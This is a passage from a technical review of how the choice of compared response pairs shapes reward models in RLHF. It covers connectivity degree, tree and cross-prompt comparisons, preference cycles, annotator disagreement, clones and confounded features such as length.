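They then varied the connectivity degree by changing how they drew the losing responses. The draws ranged from favoring losers with low rewards, which makes comparisons easy, to favoring losers with high rewards, which makes them hard. They adjusted how they drew the winners to keep the true reward the same. The connectivity degree was 3.3 when the losers were drawn evenly from all 16 items, but only 0.03 at the easy extreme and 0.006 at the hard extreme. It peaked at 4.0 when the losers were slightly worse than average. At that point, the draws favored low rewards among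 the losers exactly as much as they favored high rewards among the winners, so together the losers and winners covered the whole range.

Accuracy was poor wherever the connectivity degree was very low, but a high value didn't guarantee high accuracy. This is expected of a worst-case measure. A low value means that the data can't distinguish at least one pair of reward models in the class, and the true reward may not be in that pair.

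In a third test, Pukdee and colleagues searched for the way of drawing losers that gave the highest connectivity degree. This improved accuracy only when they had scaled up the true rewards. When the rewards were small, so were the margins, and no choice of pairs made up for that. The search also used the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have, to work out the matching winners. The researchers acknowledge this and leave practical ways of raising connectivity as an open question.

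### Four preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also calculated the connectivity degree for four real datasets: HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus more on safety; SHP, which contains answers from Reddit; and UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. They trained a separate linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each dataset, using embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback test pairs, which a strong existing reward model had relabeled.

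| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity degree (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP produced the smallest margins, but it has a much higher connectivity degree than either safety dataset and beat both by about four points. This is the best evidence in the table that connectivity degree measures something margins don't. UltraFeedback came first with a lower connectivity degree than SHP, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its larger margins. A simpler explanation is that the test pairs also came from UltraFeedback, so its training pairs had the same kinds of prompts and responses. A second test set from another source would help separate these explanations.

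Four datasets can show that the connectivity degree is worth calculating, but they are too few to show how well it predicts accuracy. The table also reports the margins of the trained reward models, whereas the theorem uses the margin of the true reward on the test pairs, which is the same in every row. Of the two safety datasets, the one with about a quarter of the other's connectivity degree produced a slightly more accurate reward model. For this experiment, Pukdee and colleagues used a version of the measure that equals 1 if training and test pairs have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's value is about 0.0009. Sampling error could explain some of the gap, because the measure depends on the worst of thousands of directions, some of which are estimated badly from 10,000 pairs. Even so, the gap is so large that only the relative sizes of the values seem usable.

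### Responses that share a beginning

Developers can also generate responses that share text. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) generate the responses to a prompt as a tree. The model writes a complete response, and a program cuts it into segments. The model then writes a different continuation from one of the cuts, and this step is repeated until the tree is full. Each path from the prompt to the end of a branch is one response, and annotators compare random pairs of responses. The usual method, which Qiu and colleagues call chain-based, generates every response independently.

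One theory uses a graph with two kinds of links between responses. Some links come from labels, and others join responses whose rewards a pretrained network already treats as related, for instance because the responses have similar meanings. Each link has a variance, and the uncertainty about two responses is the total variance along the path between them where that total is lowest. The path typically moves within a cluster of similar responses, crosses to another cluster through a label, and moves within that one. This measure resembles effective resistance, except that it counts only the best path.

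How much trees help in this theory depends on the task. Qiu and colleagues measure the task's diversity by how quickly the uncertainty within clusters falls as they divide the responses into more clusters. It falls quickly when the responses are spread out and loosely linked, but hardly at all when they form a dense network. When diversity is high and the links between similar responses remain fairly uncertain, the bound for trees is lower by a factor of up to log n / log log n, where n is the number of labels. For 20,000 labels, that factor is about 4, ignoring constants. If the links between similar responses have almost no uncertainty, independent responses have the lower bound instead. In the other cases they analyze, the two bounds are equal.

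These results give only weak grounds for preferring trees. They compare upper bounds on the error, and a smaller upper bound for trees doesn't prove a smaller error. The theory also covers only a single prompt and assumes that annotators report how strongly they prefer one response over another, which most datasets don't record.

The experiments are more encouraging. Qiu and colleagues collected about 20,000 labels for each method on each of three tasks, trained a reward model on them, and used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 supplied the labels and also judged the results:

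| Task | Trees against independent responses | Trees against the starting model | Independent responses against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (HH-RLHF) | 74% | 78% | 72% |
| School mathematics (GSM-8K) | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| Summaries of dialogues (DialogSum) | 58% | 66% | 58% |
| Average | 65% | 70% | 62% |

A judge that also supplied the labels may favor models trained on those labels. The mathematics task doesn't depend on a judge's preference because its problems have correct answers. The tree-trained model solved 51% of the test problems, compared with 43% for independent responses, 41% for DPO and 36% for the starting model. Annotators also had about 21% less text to read on average because they could skip the shared beginning, but they had no less to read for the dialogue summaries.

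It is less clear that the graph's structure caused the gain. In a tree with eight responses and two branches at each split, 16 of the 28 pairs differ from the first segment, 8 share one segment and only 4 share two. Most random pairs therefore compare whole responses, as in the usual method. In the remaining pairs, GPT-4 saw the shared beginning as context and judged only the endings. This may have made the labels more accurate, especially in mathematics, where two solutions can be identical until one goes wrong. Qiu and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effect of more accurate labels from that of a better-connected graph.

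### Comparing responses to different prompts

If comparisons on one prompt inform another through shared features, annotators could also compare responses to different prompts directly, since the Bradley-Terry formula works for any two rewards. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their paper, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) find no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to the same prompt.

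Sun and colleagues argue in the full version that cross-prompt comparisons are better than same-prompt ones. Annotators make fewer mistakes when the rewards are further apart, and two responses drawn at random from the same model for the same prompt are often about equally good. If average rewards differ between prompts, responses to different prompts will tend to be further apart in reward. They prove that cross-prompt labels are then at least as accurate on average, provided that rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with one peak and that accuracy rises with the reward gap at a diminishing rate.

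For example, suppose rewards have a variance of 1 among responses to the same prompt, and the prompts' average rewards also have a variance of 1. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, they choose the response with the higher reward in about 73% of same-prompt comparisons and about 78% of cross-prompt comparisons.

Labels that compare responses to different prompts mix the value of the prompt with the quality of the answer. We can write each reward as an offset, which is the same for all responses to the prompt, plus the response's quality relative to the others. The policy depends only on relative quality. In the example, only about 68% of cross-prompt labels favor the response with the higher relative quality, compared with 73% of same-prompt labels. The theorem counts a label as correct if it favors the response with the higher total reward, so part of the gain in accuracy comes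 from differences in offsets, which the policy doesn't need.

But the offset acts as noise only if the reward model, which takes both the prompt and the response as input, can't predict it. If the same weights predict both offsets and relative quality, cross-prompt comparisons provide more variation for estimating those weights. The covariance of the feature differences is twice the within-prompt covariance for random same-prompt pairs, and twice the sum of the within-prompt and between-prompt covariances for random cross-prompt pairs. The cross-prompt matrix constrains every pattern of error at least as tightly as the same-prompt matrix, so by this measure cross-prompt pairs are never less well connected.

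Sun and colleagues' experiments support this more favorable view. They used an existing reward model as the annotator, and it made more mistakes on close pairs. They trained each new reward model on 40,000 labels, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and responses from six language models. They then tested each one by having it pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt and checking its choice against the annotator's scores. Cross-prompt labels gave better results than same-prompt labels. All 500 responses answered the same prompt, so learning the offsets alone couldn't have helped, and the reward models must have learned more about relative quality.

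In further tests, Sun and colleagues scored ten responses per prompt and compared either the middle two or the best and worst. With the middle two, same-prompt labels often produced a reward model that was useless for choosing responses, and cross-prompt labels helped a great deal. With the best and worst, cross-prompt labels made much less difference. Two random responses differed in score about as much, on average, as the middle two. Cross-prompt comparisons may therefore help largely because they make up for pairs that are too similar. Choosing responses to the same prompt that differ more could also work, but finding them requires a reward model to begin with.

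Cross-prompt comparisons help by widening reward gaps that are too small, but widening them further would eventually do harm. The benefit of wider gaps is in some tension with Sun and colleagues' own convergence theorem, which requires that annotators seldom compare responses with very different rewards, because labels on such pairs give little information about the size of the gap.

A more basic limitation is that the simulated annotator had a score for every response and only had to compare two scores. People may not have a common scale for a poem and a tax calculation. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) showed real annotators responses to two different instructions and asked which response better answers its own instruction. This wording tells annotators to ignore the offset. The study used single-turn conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness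 data and summaries of Reddit posts.

People were able to compare responses to different prompts, but found it harder for summaries than for conversations. Human annotators agreed on 69% of same-prompt comparisons of summaries and 62% of cross-prompt ones. For conversations, the figures were 70% and 69%. When both responses had won their same-prompt comparisons, or both had lost, annotators still preferred one of them 71% of the time. For example, they compared two losing replies, one to a question about a scratching dog and the other to a request for chili recipes. They preferred the first because it at least offered an answer (dry skin), whereas the second declined to help. The same-prompt labels provide no direct comparison between these two replies.

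When annotators compared a winner with a loser from another prompt, they preferred the loser 19% of the time and judged the two tied 28% of the time. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences depend on the context of the comparison, but it could also happen if every response had a single fixed score, because the loser of a strong pair can be better than the winner of a weak pair.

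To train on these labels, Bansal and colleagues adapted DPO, because the constant Z, which cancels in ordinary DPO, doesn't cancel when the two responses answer different prompts. Their method, joint preference optimization, replaces the probability of the response given the instruction with the joint probability of both. The objective then also includes how much training has changed the probability of each instruction. The model can therefore fit an offset between prompts by changing the instruction probabilities, although the same parameters also determine the response probabilities.

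They trained Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, with labels from ChatGPT, which also judged the results against reference answers. The new method beat DPO by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on conversations. In these runs, however, it had all of DPO's labels plus an equal number of cross-prompt ones. A fairer test on the summaries kept the total the same:

| Labels | Method | Win rate against reference summaries |
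|---|---|---|
| Same-prompt only | DPO | 67.7% |
| Half same-prompt, half cross-prompt | Joint preference optimization | 71.9% |
| Cross-prompt only | Joint preference optimization | 71.7% |

The advantage of about four points therefore doesn't come from extra labels, but it could come from the change of objective as well as from the pairs. Summaries are a favorable case, since every prompt sets the same task. Bansal and colleagues doubt that the approach suits very different prompts. If one person asks how to cook fried rice and another how to steal a neighbor's wifi, annotators may favor the cooking answer because of the request. Bansal and colleagues suggest comparing only responses to similar instructions, which would keep the offsets small but also remove some of the variation that makes cross-prompt pairs informative.

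### When offsets matter

Many uses of a reward model don't require knowing the offsets. The offsets cancel in the optimal policy, in DPO on same-prompt pairs, and when a developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt or compares two policies by their average reward on the same prompts.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine how rewards compare across prompts, which matters when someone applies one threshold to all prompts. Suppose the true rewards are 2 and 1 for the two responses to one prompt, and −1 and −2 for the two responses to another. A filter that discards everything below zero should keep the first pair and discard the second. But same-prompt labels only provide information about the gap within each pair, which is 1 in both cases. A reward model that assigns 0.5 and −0.5 to both pairs fits these labels perfectly, and the filter then keeps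 one response from each prompt. The same problem arises if a developer ranks responses to many prompts on one list and keeps the top tenth for further training, or sends every response below a certain score to a human reviewer.

Even when prompts share features, same-prompt comparisons don't constrain the weight of a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, because the feature has the same value for both responses. The connectivity degree doesn't capture this problem because it counts only the variance among responses to the same prompt. If it used the variance over all prompts and responses instead, it would be zero for same-prompt data with any class of reward models that can add an offset to a prompt.

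Knowing how strong preferences are doesn't reveal the offsets either. *ResponseRank* uses signals such as how quickly an annotator answered to rank comparisons by strength of preference, including comparisons of unrelated items. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The ranking relates the gap between the two items in one pair to the gap in another, and these gaps don't depend on the offsets.

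Cross-prompt labels constrain the offsets. If every prompt had its own unknown offset, the labels would have to connect the prompts, just as they must connect responses that have separate scores. What the resulting scale measures depends on the question annotators answered. Bansal and colleagues' wording would suit a threshold for how well a response does what its user asked. It would be a poor basis for a safety filter, because a clear and complete guide to stealing wifi answers its instruction very well.

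## What is learned when no single score fits people's choices?

The results so far mostly assume that one reward per response accounts for people's choices, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. Under that assumption, every connected comparison graph leads to the same scores once there are enough labels. If it is false, different graphs can lead to different scores even with unlimited labels.

### A cycle of three responses

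Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 70% win rate means the winner's score is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The three score differences must add up to zero because the loop starts and ends at A, but here they add up to 2.54, so no set of scores can reproduce all three win rates.

Training still produces scores, and they depend on which pairs annotators compared. The table assumes unlimited labels, a β of 1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability. The lowest score is set to 0.

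| Share of labels on A–B, B–C, C–A | Scores of A, B, C | Policy for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.69, 0.85, 0 | 62%, 27%, 11% |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 0, 1.69, 0.85 | 11%, 62%, 27% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.89, 0.44, 0 | 49%, 31%, 20% |

If the dataset compares only A with B and B with C, the fitted scores rank A first and give it an 84% chance of beating C, although the true chance is 30%. If it compares only B with C and C with A, B ranks first. If it compares all three pairs equally often, the scores are equal.

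In the first two rows the scores fit the labels perfectly, so a developer would see no sign of a problem. The same is true of any graph without loops, including the chain and the star, because training can set the score difference on each link separately. A developer can see that the differences don't add up only if the comparisons include a loop.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

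### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues prove a general result about what training finds in such cases. Apart from constants, the loss that it minimizes is

average over compared pairs of KL(true chance of each outcome, fitted chance of each outcome)

KL is the same divergence as in the policy penalty, applied here to the two possible outcomes of a comparison. The average is over the comparison distribution, so each pair is weighted by how often annotators compare it. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences, where "closest" depends on which pairs are compared.

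The last row of the table shows the effect of the weights. The fitted chance that A beats B is 61%, close to the true 70%. The fitted chance that A beats C is 71%, compared with a true 30%, but this pair has only a tenth of the labels, so the large error adds little to the total loss.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the result on artificial data. They took preferences that followed the Bradley-Terry model and altered them so that no scores could fit, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. They then trained networks on between 128 and 131,072 labels:

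| Preferences | Typical error in rewards, fewest to most labels | Average error in win chances, fewest to most labels |
|---|---|---|
| Follow Bradley-Terry | 0.24 to 0.10 | 6.9 to 2.8 points |
| Altered | 0.25 to 0.07 | 10.2 to 6.6 points |

The first column of errors measures the distance from the closest model's rewards, which shrank about as much in both cases. The errors in the win chances stayed much larger for the altered preferences, because even the closest model gets those chances wrong. The test supports the claim that training converges to the closest model. It doesn't show how much a different choice of pairs would have changed the closest model, since the comparison distribution stayed fixed.

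### When the fit is exact

A developer can also create preference data so that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show that this happens if, for each prompt, the winner and the loser come independently from two separate distributions. Call these p₊ for winners and p₋ for losers. Among the comparisons of y with y′, the ratio of wins for y to wins for y′ is then

p₊(y) p₋(y′) / (p₊(y′) p₋(y))

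This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward r(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). For example, a developer might label every response from a strong model as the winner and every response from a weak one as the loser. The fitted reward then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak model to write a given response. Even when the fit is exact, this reward can differ from quality, because the strong model may also have a habit, such as using more headings, that raises the reward.

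Pairs made by editing can violate the condition. If an editor corrects one mistake in a response and the corrected version counts as the winner, the two versions share nearly all their words, so the loser almost determines the winner. The win ratio for each pair then depends on the edit that produced it, and the ratios may not be consistent around a loop. Pukdee and colleagues treat such strong dependence as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for the data.

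That sign is weak on its own, because ordinary labeling also violates the condition. Even if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly on random pairs, a good response that lost probably lost to an even better one, so winners and losers are correlated. The theorem's converse shows only that some independent process would give the same win chances, and the actual data need not come from that process. A more direct test is to compare enough pairs to form loops and check whether the score differences around each loop sum to zero.

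### Averaging over people who disagree

Disagreement among annotators is a common reason the Bradley-Terry model fails. Even if each annotator's choices follow the model, the combined choices of annotators with different rewards generally don't. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show that training on these combined choices ranks responses by Borda count. This score, named after a voting rule, is here a response's average chance of beating the other responses.

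At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, a response with a higher score also has a higher predicted share of wins, so the scores rank responses in the same order as their actual shares. The proof assumes unlimited labels, uniformly random pairs and a separate score for each response, with some regularization to keep the scores finite. If annotators compare some pairs more often than others, the order can differ, because a good response compared only with excellent ones may win less often than a poor one compared only with terrible ones.

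The Borda count barely reflects how much an outcome matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which supports low-income students. If these users make up 80% of annotators, a response that leaves out the grant wins about 80% of the time, even though the omission seriously harms the other students and is only a small convenience for the majority.

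The result also depends on which other responses are in the pool. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally large groups:

| Response | Reward for group 1 | Reward for group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second response has the highest average reward, but it beats the first only 50.2% of the time, because a large reward gap within a group can't raise that group's win rate above 100%. The first response beats the third 57% of the time and the second beats it only 52% of the time, so comparisons with the third favor the first. If the third makes up 2% of sampled responses and the other two are equally common, DPO ranks the second response highest. At 4%, DPO ranks the first response highest, even with unlimited labels.

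Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal using a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for the four answers separately for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The answer with the highest Borda count was the second or third choice of each group, and a moderate change in how often each answer appeared put a different answer first. They selected this question from a larger set, so the example shows that such reversals can occur with realistic preferences but not how common they are.

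Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility a method achieves, and take the largest ratio over all populations. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the chance of choosing one response over another is the logistic function of b times the difference in utility. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about b/2, which is 2.5 when b is 5.

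When RLHF and DPO limit departure from the reference policy, the worst-case ratio grows exponentially with b if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. If the draws are correlated, the ratio has no upper limit, even for a fixed b. This is a much stronger reason to choose pairs carefully, although it concerns the worst possible population and sampling scheme rather than typical ones.

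Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem. It looks for the policy that does best in head-to-head comparisons against its strongest opponent, without fitting a reward. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst case stays at about b/2 however the pairs are sampled. It uses the win rate on each pair, so comparing one pair more often makes that win rate more precise without giving the pair more influence. In the cycle, it gives each response a probability of a third even if 90% of the labels are on two of the pairs. It still needs some labels on the third pair because it has no formula for filling in a missing win rate.

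### Near-duplicate responses

If the scores depend on which responses are in the pool, adding a near-copy of one response can change them. Suppose annotators compare all pairs equally often in the cycle above, which gives A, B and C equal scores. We then add C′, a copy of C with one word changed, and again have annotators compare all pairs equally often.

| Response | Chance of beating each opponent | Average |
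|---|---|---|
| A | B 70%, C 30%, C′ 30% | 43% |
| B | A 30%, C 70%, C′ 70% | 57% |
| C | A 70%, B 30%, C′ 50% | 50% |
| C′ | A 70%, B 30%, C 50% | 50% |

B now comes first, with a score 0.2 above C and 0.4 above A, even though nobody's preferences have changed. B gains because it does well against C and is now compared with it twice. If preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, the copy would make no difference with unlimited labels.

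Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method with regularization isn't robust to such near-duplicates, or clones. In their text example, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model trained on the original dataset gave the highest average reward to answers about romance, but the one trained with extra near-duplicates gave it to answers about art.

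Their remedy is to weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. A copy shares the original's weight, so the pair counts for about as much as the original did alone. In the cycle, halving the weights of C and C′ makes all the scores equal again. In the Paris experiment, the weighted method gave each topic about the same reward with and without the clones.

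To compute the weights, developers must decide what the space of responses is and how to measure distance in it. Procaccia and colleagues used embeddings and got similar results with several choices of space. They don't claim to know how common clones are in real datasets, and their proof assumes that annotators compare every pair many times. But the problem also arises without accidental copies when developers sample responses from one model. A type of answer that the model writes often will appear in the pool many times, and responses that do well against it will gain.

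### Finding groups that the labels don't name

One way to avoid a single compromise is to learn what different groups want, but most datasets make this difficult because they record only which response won. A 50–50 split, for example, could mean that half of people firmly prefer one response and half the other, that everyone is choosing inconsistently, or that people have no preference and pick at random because the interface requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous labels can't distinguish these cases, no matter how many labels are collected.

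Asking the same person about the same pair twice helps distinguish the three cases. Two different annotators disagree half the time in all of them, but one annotator asked twice never disagrees with herself in the first case and does so half the time in the other two. Letting annotators abstain then distinguishes inconsistent choices from a lack of preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested this method only in simulations, and it assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given their views. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, random choices will look like firm preferences.

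If each person judges only one pair, varying the pairs cannot reveal groups with different tastes. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows this with two groups of equal size and opposite tastes. Suppose a response's reward is its formality multiplied by 2 for half of people and by −2 for the rest. If one group prefers a response to another 90% of the time, the other group prefers it 10% of the time, and the average is 50%. The average is 50% for every pair, so the labels look the same as if everyone were indifferent.

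We can tell these cases apart by having people choose among three responses. Suppose the responses have a formality of −1, 0 and 1. Under the extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to three options, people in the first group pick the most formal response 87% of the time, the middle one 12% and the least formal 2%. The second group does the reverse. Over both groups, each extreme wins 44% of the time and the middle response 12%. If everyone were indifferent, each would win a third of the time.

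Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem that econometricians proved in 2012 to show that this works much more generally. With unlimited people, one choice each from three or more responses identifies the whole distribution of weights. A full ranking isn't necessary, since a favorite is enough. The theorem has several assumptions:

- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and their choices follow the extended Bradley-Terry formula.
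- The distribution of weights doesn't have very heavy tails. Normal and uniform distributions both qualify.
- The features of the responses can vary freely in every direction around zero.
- A person's weights are independent of the prompts and responses that the person sees.

The last two conditions are hard to meet for language models. A pool of very similar responses won't vary in every direction, and people who write their own prompts may choose topics that reflect their tastes. The theorem also doesn't give the number of people needed for a good estimate. Collecting many varied comparisons from each person is an alternative that needs only pairs, but the number of comparisons per person must grow with the number of features.

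Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person chose once from either two or three short descriptions of behavior. The researchers' method alternates between estimating which group each person belongs to and training a separate policy for each group. On the two opposed groups, the best policy predicted 52% and 55% of choices correctly after training on pairs, and 58% for both after training on triples. Policies trained with the true group labels reached 76% and 77%, so most of the gap remained. Part of the gain from triples may come from the extra information in a choice among three, rather than from identifiability.

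### Sampling responses that people disagree about

No labeling format can reveal a disagreement if the responses don't differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examined this with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected the responses to express values that differed along two dimensions, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression.

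Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, all of them leaned toward secular and self-expressive answers, and the range they covered matched only 41% of participants' scores. On average across models, four responses sampled from the same model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one answer emphasizing security 30% of the time. Because these answers are usually missing, labels on such sets of responses provide little information about whether people want them.

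Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four responses together and to make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. The shares rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction didn't name specific values.

They also tested the effect on training, using prompts from PRISM, the dataset that supplied the example about the South African president. A GPT-4o judge labeled each pair according to one chosen value, and the researchers checked whether training moved a model toward that value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples beat the original model only about half the time, even when the samples came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on dissimilar responses from a single model beat it about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge supplied the labels and scored the results,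 but this was true of every pool, so it doesn't easily explain the difference. The test shows that models can learn one value at a time from dissimilar responses, but not that training can recover a mixture of groups from unlabeled data.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, used this sampling method to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose the best of four responses in conversations of two to four turns. In the first turn, a model wrote three of the responses together, and the fourth was an ordinary response from a Llama model.

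Other features of the design also make differences between people easier to study. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts, whereas PRISM has one annotator per prompt. The median annotator contributed 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and the dataset identifies who made each one. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Choosing among four responses meets the theorem's requirement of at least three options, but annotators wrote many of the prompts themselves, which may violate its independence assumption.

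Comparing dissimilar responses leaves open how to combine people's preferences into one score. If developers pool all the labels and fit a single reward model, the ranking still depends on the mix of responses in the pool. Adding more traditional answers reveals who prefers them, but it also changes what every other answer is compared with.

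## What can the chosen pairs leave undetermined?

Even if one reward per response accounts for everyone's choices, more labels on the same kind of pair may not fully determine those rewards. If two features of the responses always change together, the labels can't determine which of them people care about. The trained policy may also produce responses unlike any that annotators compared.

### Quality and length

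Suppose a response's reward is a weighted sum of its quality and its length, with weights w₁ and w₂. In every compared pair, the better answer is also the longer one, by 1 on each scale. The feature difference is then always (1, 1), and the difference in reward is always w₁ + w₂. If the better answer wins 73% of the time, the weights must add up to 1, but the labels reveal nothing else about them:

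| Weight on quality | Weight on length | Better answer wins if longer | Better answer wins if shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 73% | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |

Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero ends with both at 0.5, because every label changes them by the same amount. A policy trained on that reward would gain as much from padding an answer as from improving it.

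A pair in which the better answer is shorter by 1 has a feature difference of (1, −1), so we can estimate w₁ − w₂ from its labels. The first kind of pair gives w₁ + w₂, so half the sum of the two results is w₁ and half their difference is w₂. One conflicting pair makes both weights identifiable, but a precise estimate still requires many labels. If the responses are closely matched, n₁ labels on the first kind of pair and n₂ on the second give each weight a variance of 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.28 with 100 labels on each kind, and ±0.64 with 190 on one and 10 on the other.

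### How much overlap do preference data have?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat preference learning as a causal inference problem in which the pair shown to an annotator is the treatment and the label is the outcome. Just as a medical trial can't measure the effect of a drug combination that no patient received, preference data can't measure the effect of a combination of features that no annotator saw. The usual remedy is to require overlap, meaning that every combination has some chance of occurring. Whole texts can't meet this requirement because almost every text is unique, so they require overlap only for the features that affect people's preferences.

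Some combinations of features are naturally rare. Complete answers tend to be long, so few are also concise, and answers to professional questions are rarely informal. To measure the effect of such correlations, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback responses with scores for truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and hid both scores from the reward model. They varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data, then tested the model on pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

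| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

When the two scores conflict, their weighted sum varies less, so the pairs are closer and harder to order. This, rather than missing overlap, probably explains the gap in the top row. The fall of 6.7 points down the last column is the better measure of the effect of missing overlap. The problem also occurs in real data, since the correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63. None of the correlations was perfect, so unlimited labels would still have identified the reward. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore describe the loss as statistical, like the wide margin of error with only ten conflicting labels.

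It also matters which prompts are judged for which goal. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models that took the annotator's goal as an input, then tested them on predicting, for example, what an annotator who wanted helpfulness would choose on a prompt from the harmlessness set. When goal and prompt type matched perfectly in training, all three designs they tried scored just under 55%, barely better than chance. Accuracy rose as they mixed goals and prompt types in the training data. Such matching between goal and prompt type is another risk of letting annotators write their own prompts.

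### Equally accurate reward models

Developers usually check a reward model on test pairs from the same source as the training pairs. Those test pairs can't show whether the model rewards quality or length, because the two are correlated in the same way as in the training pairs. A reward that depends only on quality would get exactly the same score as one that depends only on length.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* how much equally accurate reward models can differ. They pretrained five copies of a network, changing only the random seed, then trained each copy five times as a reward model, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models for each task and network size. The standard deviation of their test accuracy was less than one percentage point on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful conversation.

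The reward models disagreed much more about responses selected for a high reward. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Near-ties could explain some of this, but the chosen response also scored much lower under reward models with a different pretraining seed than under those with the same seed, which suggests systematic differences. Larger networks didn't remove this gap, and reinforcement learning against one reward model made the others disagree more. The human labels were the same throughout, so they didn't determine these differences, which came from the random seeds.

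Averaging several reward models reduced the problem but did not remove it. All the models in an ensemble could share an error, such as favoring wordy summaries or a formulaic style of answer. If every reward model gives quality and length equal weight, so does their average. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if an ensemble's average reward is biased, the policy converges to the optimal policy for that biased reward.

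Another reason accuracy doesn't determine how well the trained policy does is that it ignores the distance between two rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested a reward model made by shrinking the gaps between responses' true rewards while keeping their order. This reward model was perfectly accurate, but policies trained on it did worse than those trained on less accurate reward models that separated the responses more clearly.

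### Pairs with fewer differences

One way to separate two features is to write a counterfactual pair, two versions of a response that differ in only one of them. If they differ only in quality, the feature difference is (1, 0) and we can estimate w₁ directly from the labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend controlling features this way rather than collecting whatever pairs arise. But an edit intended to change one feature may change others.

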